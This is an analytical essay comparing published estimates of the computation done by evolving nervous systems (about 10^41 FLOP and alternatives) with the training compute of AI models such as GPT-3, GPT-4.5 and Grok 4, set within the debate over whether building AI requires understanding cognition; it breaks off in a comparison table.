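# Evolution's computation and AI training compute: how large the gap is and what it shows

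## The two quantities and the dispute they come from

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that all the nervous systems that lived between the first neurons and modern humans did the equivalent of about 10^41 floating-point operations. The largest AI training run with a published estimate took about 5 × 10^26. The first number is roughly 200 trillion times the second, or a little over 14 orders of magnitude larger.

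People compare the two because each is the computation used by a search that produced something intelligent, or at least something that does work for which people need intelligence. If the two searches are enough alike, the ratio measures how much less computation AI training took. Even if the numbers are right, it could be wrong to infer from the ratio, as people often do, that AI developers' methods are many orders of magnitude more efficient than natural selection.

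### A network with nine parameters

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A very small one might estimate the price of a house from its floor area and age. Two intermediate units each multiply the area by one parameter and the age by another, add the two products, and add a third parameter. If the result is below zero, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the result. A final unit combines the two outputs with the same kind of arithmetic to give the price. This network has nine parameters, three for each unit. The large networks behind chatbots have billions or more, but most of their arithmetic is of this kind.

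One addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or *FLOP*. Each unit needs two multiplications and two additions, so one price estimate takes 12 FLOP. *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, and multiplying it by a time gives the total FLOP. For example, a machine running at 1,000 FLOP/s does 3.6 million FLOP in an hour. (Many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the total, and some mix them up.) An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 14 orders of magnitude is a factor of 10^14.

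The nine parameters start out random, so the predicted prices are meaningless. Training is the search for better values. In *gradient descent*, the computer runs the network on houses whose prices are known, measures the error, and works out a slope for each parameter, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. Then it moves all nine a small step in the direction that lowers the error. *Backpropagation* finds all the slopes in a single run backwards through the calculation, starting from the error. In large networks, this backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward run. By that rule, both runs together take about 36 FLOP per example here. Training on a million examples takes about 36 million FLOP, and this total is the *training compute*. It leaves out the computation needed to change the parameters, which is small when many examples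 share each step.

*Selection* works on the same nine numbers without using slopes. The computer makes a hundred randomly altered copies of the network, runs each on the same thousand houses, and replaces the ninety worst with altered copies of the ten best. One round takes 1.2 million FLOP. The scores show which copies did better, but not which of the nine numbers was responsible.

In nature, the variant is an organism, the trial is its whole life, and the score is the number of its offspring that live to breed. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations (FLOP), so the figure of 10^41 is an estimate of how many FLOP a computer would need to reproduce what neurons did over the course of evolution.

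### The complexity brake

The comparison matters mostly because of an older argument, about whether anyone can build an intelligence without first understanding one.

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the essay "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They criticized the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2045 superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity", a break in history past which nobody can foresee events. Kurzweil reasoned from exponential trends. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, he expected the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the current rate.

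Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware is no use without software to match. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of their essay, identifies three possible sources for that software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or the construction of something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of what they called the *complexity brake*: as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, so each advance is harder than the one before.

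Their main example was the brain. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes a passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer's memory, which consists of billions of identical transistors. Evolution has shaped each of the brain's circuits separately for its own job, so what is learned about one circuit does not easily carry over to the next, and closer study keeps revealing more variation. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

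This is a loose forecast because, as AI Impacts points out, its claims are qualitative. Nobody can work out from "progress is slow" and "there is far to go" whether researchers will get there by a given year. Later writers have put figures on related ideas. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, collects evidence that good ideas become harder to find. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, from 1971 to 2014 only by raising research spending enough to offset an eighteenfold drop in research productivity. Gwern discusses a related argument by the writer Ramez Naam that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to design. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent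 as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself.

### The reply from optimization

The brake that Allen and Greaves describe slows *understanding*. It slows the arrival of AI only if building AI requires a deep understanding of cognition, which their critics disputed. Allen and Greaves stated this premise outright in a sentence that the online collection *Existential risk from AI* reproduces: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

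Within days, Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that engineers could scan a brain in enough detail and run the copy without knowing how it worked. Allen and Greaves had already partly answered this argument by noting that a scan records where the parts are, but a working model also requires knowing what each part does over time. Cannon replied that scanners would improve in that respect too, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging. This is weak evidence, because the technique tracks blood flow through regions containing very many neurons and does not record what single neurons do.

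The stronger reply is that the copy is unnecessary too. A search can generate variants, keep the ones that meet a specified measure of success, and repeat. Natural selection produced human brains this way, with no understanding involved. Similarly, on a small scale, someone with no theory of house prices can train the house-price network, because the search finds suitable values for its nine numbers.

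Most of this was in print before 2011. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had argued since 1976 that the natural examples of intelligence should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", much as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means. The second, which contains everything contestable in the argument, is that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

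The reply to Allen and Greaves shows that a theory of *cognition* is not a precondition for building AI, but it does not show that engineers can do without theory altogether. Somebody still has to choose the arrangement of the units, the measure of error and the search procedure, and Allen and Greaves thought the brake applied to AI research as well. Progress in AI so far fits the reply better than it fits their argument. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective from 2026, credits the improvement in AI since 2020 to larger amounts of computation and to algorithms that became about three times as efficient each year, neither of which required neuroscientists to explain the brain first.

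Thorstad's version of the worry is harder to answer this way. He holds that the growing difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it. A blind search can also use up its easy finds first.

### What evolution's method would cost

One objection is that natural selection, although it needs no understanding, acted on a planet full of animals for hundreds of millions of years. If optimization without understanding requires resources on that scale, it is out of reach for engineers, and they need the understanding after all.

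Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined this quantitatively in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. They first separated two arguments that Moravec and Chalmers had not distinguished. According to the "argument from problem difficulty", evolution's success suggests that the problem is not terribly hard, so clever engineers will find some way to solve it. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to rerun the relevant selection, and so will get comparable results. This second argument, unlike the first, requires an estimate of how much computation the rerun would take.

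Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, sustained for a year, and called this requirement "severely out of reach". Multiplying this rate by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's total of 10^41 is towards the low end of that range. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining one order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude, just about reaching 10^31 FLOP/s, the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

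They did not think this settled the matter, because a human engineer need not repeat evolution's waste. Much natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer who selected for intelligence alone could avoid much of this waste. They could not tell whether that would reduce the computation by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The literal argument therefore depended on the gains from cleverer search, which nobody had measured.

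Most of their paper is about a different problem, which also affects how to interpret estimates of evolution's computation. Any species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. A total for Earth's history covers only one success and leaves out the computation on planets where intelligence never evolved.

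Cotra used evolution for a new purpose, to help forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. To estimate how much computation the training would take, she set out six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity. For evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in animals at any one moment. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the passage in full. It gives the result as 10^41, although Astral Codex Ten reports it as 10^45. This was the highest of the six estimates. In its 2022 guide to Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI lists central estimates of 10^28 to 10^37 FLOP for the other five and puts her weight on the evolution hypothesis at 10%.

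For that hypothesis, Cotra assumed that developers' architectures and algorithms would turn out "about as efficient as natural selection". For another estimate, based on the computation one brain does between birth and the age of 32, she raised the requirement, partly because the things people build tend to compare badly with their natural counterparts. Sempere treats the evolution figure as an upper bound, because he thinks anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would very probably get something as intelligent as a human. He objects that 10^41 is too low for an upper bound, since it covers the neurons but not the world they responded to.

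The argument from the gap concludes the opposite of what Cotra assumed. It takes 10^41 as the amount of computation natural selection needed to produce intelligence, and compares it with the computation developers have used to train capable models, at most about 5 × 10^26 by published estimates. On this reading, the difference of 14 orders of magnitude is the savings that Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate. It would follow that search without understanding needed a prohibitive amount of computation only in nature's version, and that the rejoinder on behalf of Allen and Greaves fails.

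### Two questions in one ratio

The size of the gap depends on which animals to include, how finely to simulate a neuron, whether to count the computation needed to simulate the environment, and which AI model to compare against. Shulman and Bostrom's range alone spans 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's guide put the gap at 17 orders of magnitude, measured against PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. The gap has narrowed since then because developers spend more on training, so the narrowing doesn't indicate that their methods have become less efficient.

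The gap in computation is a fair measure of relative efficiency only if both searches start from the same point, do the same task, and reach the same result. In the house-price network, suppose selection needs 3,000 rounds, or 3.6 billion FLOP, to reach the accuracy that gradient descent reached with 36 million. The ratio of 100 is a fair comparison, because both procedures began with the same random network and reduced the same error to the same level. But the ratio could also be 100 if selection had to discover how to arrange the units as well, or kept copies mostly for some merit other than accurate prices, or if gradient descent began from numbers somebody had already tuned and stopped at a worse accuracy. In those cases it would not show which procedure searches better. A larger ratio would not solve this problem. If Sempere is right and evolution's true computation is many orders of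 magnitude above 10^41 FLOP, the gap grows, but the two searches still differ in the same ways.

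## Estimating the computation done by evolving nervous systems

Nobody can observe what extinct nervous systems did, so researchers estimate their computation by multiplying a few rough numbers. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) multiplies the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and by the FLOP/s a computer would need to reproduce the neural activity of one animal.

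### Cotra's three factors

Nearly all animals have neurons. Cotra therefore dates the first nervous systems to the point at which animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. (Later in the same passage she calls the period about a billion years, or 3.2 × 10^16 seconds.)

For the number of animals she uses nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic roundworms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, by the estimate she cites, and she takes 10^21. She assumes that reproducing one worm's neural activity takes 10^4 FLOP/s. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect each other, so this is a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. The product is:

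10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^41 FLOP

Worms count for this much because there are so many of them. Cotra puts a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 100 billion worms. At that rate, seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' total of 10^25. But before agriculture, according to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than ten million people were alive at a time, which makes at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. If people lived in such numbers for 300,000 years, or about 10^13 seconds, their brains did 10^35 FLOP. That is a millionth of the 10^41 total, so the period of evolution in which humans appeared hardly affects it.

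The estimate uses today's nematodes, from which humans do not descend, as stand-ins for early animals with nervous systems. Nobody knows how many such small animals were alive 500 million years ago. Cotra thinks the number has probably stayed similar, but she gives no evidence for this. She also leaves out other small animals, and insects alone could have more neurons in total than the worms. Shulman and Bostrom give each of the world's 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 insect neurons. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms like it have only 3 × 10^23. Tiny animals did most of the computation on either count, though the insect figure is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have just a few thousand neurons each.

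Cotra acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and she spent the least time on this hypothesis of her six. She also gives two reasons why 10^41 may be too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and in an animal with very few neurons, simulating what its DNA does could take more computation than simulating its nervous system.

She kept the figure at 10^41 anyway, because she thought another error roughly made up for the undercount. Engineers could use smaller populations or measure fitness with less noise, so they would need less computation than evolution did. She calls leaving the number alone "an easy fudge". This works for her forecast of how much computation engineers will need, but the gap depends on how much computation nervous systems actually did, and 10^41 is still an undercount of that.

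In a passage comparing evolution with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, Cotra puts the animals' combined rate at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, which gives 3 × 10^40 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. She does not explain the difference, but a factor of three is small beside the other uncertainties. The 10^45 in Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten is much further off, since Cotra's text has 10^41 both where she does the multiplication and where she lists the median for each hypothesis.

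### What it means to give a neuron a FLOP rate

The FLOP/s per animal is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because nobody could measure it, even in a living worm. A neuron receives chemical signals through its synapses, and its voltage rises or falls in response. In most human neurons, a high enough voltage sets off a pulse that travels to other neurons. To express this activity in FLOP, someone has to choose a mathematical model of the neuron and count the arithmetic operations in it. A more detailed model gives a larger number for the same neuron.

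How much detail a model of the brain needs depends on its purpose. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, had a practical purpose in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. One of his four methods, the "mechanistic" method, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks equally well. A model can meet this standard while ignoring most of the brain's chemistry.

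Following Carlsmith, Cotra assumes that a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. In the simplest model, each signal adds a number to a running total in the receiving neuron. This takes one FLOP, so the range in FLOP/s is the same. The model needs more arithmetic if a signal's effect depends on how recently the synapse was active or where the signal reaches the cell, or if the synapse changes as the animal learns. At 100 FLOP per signal, the range becomes 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Cotra's central value is 10^15 FLOP/s.

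Other methods widen the range. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of criticisms of Cotra's 10^41, Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates Carlsmith collected for the brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a range of nearly ten orders of magnitude for a single organ that scientists can examine directly. Carlsmith says that neuroscience gives little ground for confidence in any such number, and he offers his own as best guesses based on inconclusive evidence.

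If the same uncertainty applied proportionally to worms, Cotra's 10^41 could be anything from 10^38 to about 7 × 10^47. But it may not, because most neurons in *C. elegans* signal through smooth changes in voltage rather than pulses, so a method based on counting pulses can't be used to work out how often a worm's synapse needs updating. Cotra's allowance of about one FLOP per synapse per second is a reasonable extension of her figure for humans, but nobody has checked whether a model using so little computation would behave like a worm.

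### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They start from the 10^24 insect neurons and add one order of magnitude for copepods (small crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at a time. They then list how much computation several models of the neuron would require, without choosing one.

The simplest single-neuron models take about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Multicompartment models, which divide each neuron into many pieces and compute the currents in each, take three or four orders of magnitude more than that. Models that treat a group of neurons as one unit could take between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two or three orders of magnitude less than the simplest single-neuron models.

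To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than nature, so it needs a speed of 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s per neuron. The last column of the table converts this speed to a total number of FLOP, which would be the same if the run took ten years at a tenth of the speed.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
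|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simplest single-neuron models | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

The top of this range matches the published range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but the bottom is higher. Even with the least computationally demanding models Shulman and Bostrom mention, their factors give 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the 10^31 they print. With the simplest single-neuron models, the low end would be 10^37. They may have reached 10^31 by mistakenly taking the three orders of magnitude between these two kinds of model off 10^34, the product of neurons and speed-up alone, instead of off 10^37.

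With the recomputed low end, the total starts at 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10^41, which was inside the earlier range, is now just below the lowest total that Shulman and Bostrom's factors can produce.

Their total for the simplest single-neuron models is about 3,000 times Cotra's. They count about 30 times as many neurons as her worms have, because they include insects and larger animals. They also allow 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, about 30 times her figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a 302-neuron worm, or about 33 per neuron. The remaining factor of three comes from the length of time, since they use a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, and she rounds to 10^16.

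Of these differences, evidence could narrow only the one in the number of neurons, through better counts of insects and the neurons in their brains. The computation assumed per neuron matters far more. It changes Shulman and Bostrom's total by ten orders of magnitude, and it depends on how simple a model can be while still producing the behaviour that selection acted on, which nobody knows. The high end is hard to defend as an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution, because a multicompartment model reproduces details inside each cell that may not affect whether an animal finds food. The low end is no easier to defend, because grouping neurons into one unit requires knowing which details can be left out.

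### Estimates from energy

Another approach uses energy to set an upper limit, instead of counting animals. Computation takes energy, and almost all the energy available to life on Earth came from the sun, so the amount of sunlight limits how much computation nervous systems could have done.

Ege Erdil, whose unpublished notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, began with the Landauer limit, a physical law that sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information (a 0 or 1). This minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Ordinary computation constantly erases bits, so the limit can be used to calculate the maximum computation possible with a given amount of energy.

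Erdil puts Earth's yearly energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures. He then makes four deductions:

- two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems run far above the minimum;
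- two or three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution;
- two because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3.

These deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36 a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. This may be where Alexander's 10^45 came from, since the number is the same and it is also an estimate of evolution's computation. Erdil's total is meant as a generous ceiling on the computation brains did, not an estimate of it. The deductions are also guesses, and taking all of them at one extreme or the other gives 10^43 or 10^46 FLOP.

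The same limit helps explain the top of Carlsmith's range. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP took just one erasure, the brain could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's highest figure is therefore a physical upper limit, and there is little reason to think that brains come close to it.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower Erdil's ceiling by replacing the theoretical minimum with an efficiency found in nature. They reason that the average joule of sunlight did less computing than the average joule a person uses, since much of the sunlight was reflected into space or warmed the air. Assuming that all the energy produced computation as efficiently as a human does would therefore overestimate the total. They calculate the energy used per FLOP by dividing the human brain's power use by the FLOP/s it performs.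 Using the whole body's power instead gives a higher figure, because the body uses about five times as much energy as the brain. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 at the body's. Their best guesses are much lower, about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

The numbers Ahuja and Schmidt published do not follow from the method they describe. Their closeness to Cotra's 10^41 is therefore less reassuring than it looks, even though the method uses no animal counts. Over a billion years, Earth's energy budget comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Dividing the energy budget by the energy per FLOP gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times their upper bound of 6 × 10^40.

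Ahuja and Schmidt must have made some further reduction. Reducing the energy by a factor of several million would be reasonable, because plants capture only a small part of the sunlight, animals eat only some of what plants store, and nervous systems use only some of what animals eat. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides "energy in the system" by the energy needed for one FLOP, and "energy in the system" could mean the energy left after such a reduction. If so, the upper bound depends almost entirely on the size of the reduction, which their written explanation does not give. They did the work part-time over two months and published it as a draft that they might not have fully fact-checked. Until someone explains the missing step, their figures are weak support for 10^41.

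The methods are also less independent than they look. The brain and body methods both need a figure for the FLOP/s of a human brain, so the spread in Carlsmith's estimates affects them as much as it affects Cotra's method. Erdil's version avoids the brain figure but relies on guesses about how far nature falls short of the physical limit. Ahuja and Schmidt ran the Landauer version with their own inputs and got a best guess of 6 × 10^41, with bounds of 6 × 10^35 and 6 × 10^46.

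### The missing environment

Evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, but anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate one. Sempere objects that the 10^41 estimate leaves out the computation this would take. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so computing that activity also requires computing what there was to sense. He compares this to running AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which requires simulating the board as well as the network that chooses the moves.

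Simulating a single simple world would take very little computation by comparison. One of Sempere's examples is Minecraft, a computer game in which players explore and dig through a landscape of blocks. He estimates that it needs hardware running at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for all of evolutionary time would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For a more realistic case, they use a simulation of Earth's atmosphere on a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or about four trillionths of 10^41. They acknowledge that this is an overestimate, because the supercomputer simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes. At 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, a billion years would take only 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

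These worlds are too crude, though. The Minecraft hardware handles the surroundings of one player, and a weather simulation contains no predators, leaves or smells. A fairer test is how detailed a shared world could be if simulating it took as much computation as simulating all the neurons in it. Cotra's worms use 10^25 FLOP/s, and Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is enough for one Minecraft machine on every five-by-five-metre patch, oceans included. The total would rise from 10^41 to 2 × 10^41, a negligible change for estimates like these.

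Simulating the environment would take much more computation if each creature needed a detailed world of its own. One Minecraft machine for each of the 10^21 worms would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, which is 50 million times Cotra's total. If only ten billion large animals got a machine each, the machines would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is negligible next to the computation for the neurons. The estimate therefore depends on how much detail a worm needs, which is probably very little. A nervous system that needs 10^4 FLOP/s to simulate cannot take in much of what a machine 50 million times as powerful computes about the worm's surroundings. Cotra, in discussing how developers might train future models, likewise expects an environment to take much less computation to run than the agent inside it.

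Jennifer Lin, another critic whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, points out that brains also need bodies with senses and limbs that respond realistically to the world. She thinks simulating bodies and the environment could take up a significant share of the computation needed to rerun evolution, but she does not estimate that share. Even if it were 90%, the total would be only ten times the computation for the neurons alone.

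The largest published estimate drops the idea of a simplified world altogether. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that evolution's computation includes everything that happened in all organisms and their surroundings. Since mutations are changes in DNA molecules, a true upper bound would require simulating molecules. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct it, the calculation is:

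10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP

The original post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error. They also find the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and the estimate of computation per atom far too low. Atoms affect each other, so the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so each atom must be updated about 10^15 times per simulated second. If simulating evolution required this level of detail, 10^60 would be too low by at least 15 orders of magnitude.

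There is little reason to think that reproducing evolution would require simulating every atom in the environment. Most of those atoms were in rock, water or air, where a rough average of their behaviour would have affected animals in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom go further and think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That may be right, but an estimate of the computation needed for such an environment would no longer describe what evolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence. They gave up partly because the result would have depended on their own speculation about what evolution needed, which a historical figure was meant to avoid.

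The neuron-only total is the fairer one to compare with AI training compute. A language model's training compute includes the arithmetic in the network but not a simulation of the world in which people wrote its training text. Adding the computation needed to simulate a world to evolution's total alone would widen the gap only because the two totals covered different things.

### The estimates compared

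The starting date also matters. Erdil thinks that every ability relevant to general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, and counting only those years would cut Cotra's total by a factor of about 60.

The table below gives totals in FLOP, converted from rates where necessary. The totals include all the activity described, whether or not it helped the search for intelligence, and do not adjust for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. 10^41 is near the low end of the estimates that count neurons. The total is 3 × 10^44 with the simplest single-neuron models. A total much below 10^41 requires assuming that a synapse needs less than one FLOP per second or that small animals used to be far scarcer than they are now.

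| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Neural activity of 10^21 worm-sized animals for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | FLOP/s per animal |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | Activity of 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | Detail of the neuron model |
| Shulman and Bostrom, recomputed from their factors | The same | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Detail of the neuron model |
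| Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy budget could have paid for, after deductions | 10^45 | How far nature falls short of the Landauer limit |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain efficiency | Computation from Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human brain | At most 6 × 10^40; best guess 9 × 10^37 | Share of the energy included |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body efficiency | Computation from Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human body | At most 2 × 10^40; best guess 2 × 10^37 | Share of the energy included |
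| One shared world, from Sempere's objection | The environment only, to add to the neurons | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 | Size and detail of the world |
| A Minecraft machine for every worm | The environment only, to add to the neurons | 5 × 10^48 | Number of animals that need a detailed world |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | FLOP per atom |

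## Training compute of capable models and the size of the gap

AI training compute is much easier to estimate than evolution's computation, because the training runs are recent and ran on machines of known speed. Some developers also publish a model's size and the amount of training data. Most of the leading developers stopped doing so around 2023, so outsiders have to estimate compute from chip counts, test scores or remarks by executives.

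### Counting operations and counting chips

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a simple network, as Cotra notes, each parameter does roughly one multiplication and one addition whenever the network runs, so a forward run takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward run adds another 4 FLOP at the usual ratio of two to one, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues defend in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. The total is therefore:

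training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

This formula works for any dense model whose developer publishes both numbers. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the parameter count in the formula is the number used per token.

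Programs that learn by playing against themselves (self-play) need a different calculation. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played about 29 million games of Go against itself during training. A game lasts about 200 moves, and the program ran its network about 1,600 times to choose each move. One run of the network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so the games took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Adjusting the parameters added less than 1%, so nearly all the training compute went into producing examples to learn from.

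If a developer keeps the design secret, the usual approach is to count the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Nvidia's H100 chip, which developers used widely for training in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

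OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is a good example. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. Values near the middle of those ranges, with 40% utilization, give:

60,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 10^7 seconds = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

With every input at its lowest the result is 9 × 10^25, and with every input at its highest it is 7 × 10^26.

A third method estimates undisclosed training compute from test scores. More training compute usually means better scores, so Epoch AI fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to estimate another model's compute from its scores. On models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The worst error in the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, with an estimate 4.6 times too high.

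For GPT-4.5, the score method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the lowest estimate from counting chips and about a quarter of the middle estimate. A factor of four is probably a better guide to the uncertainty about a model whose training compute is secret than the average error, a factor of 2.2. A fourfold error would matter a great deal when comparing two laboratories, but it is only 0.6 orders of magnitude, and the gap with evolution is more than 14 orders of magnitude.

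The estimate for Grok 4, the largest run with a published figure, has a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimates that training this language model, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. It bases this on what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chip-hours would yield 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies a utilization of nearly 60%, which is higher than usual. At 30–50%, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26. Some of the training may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips. The published figure is probably right to within a factor of about two.

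### The gap for each model

The table compares each run's compute with 10^41 FLOP for evolution. It also shows how many seconds evolution would take to do the same amount of computation, using Cotra's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at one time. The last column compares each run with her estimate of 10^24 FLOP for the computation one human brain does between birth and about age 32.

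| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis and uncertainty | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Seconds of evolution | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 2017 | 3 × 10^23 | Number of self-play games; a factor of about 2 | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
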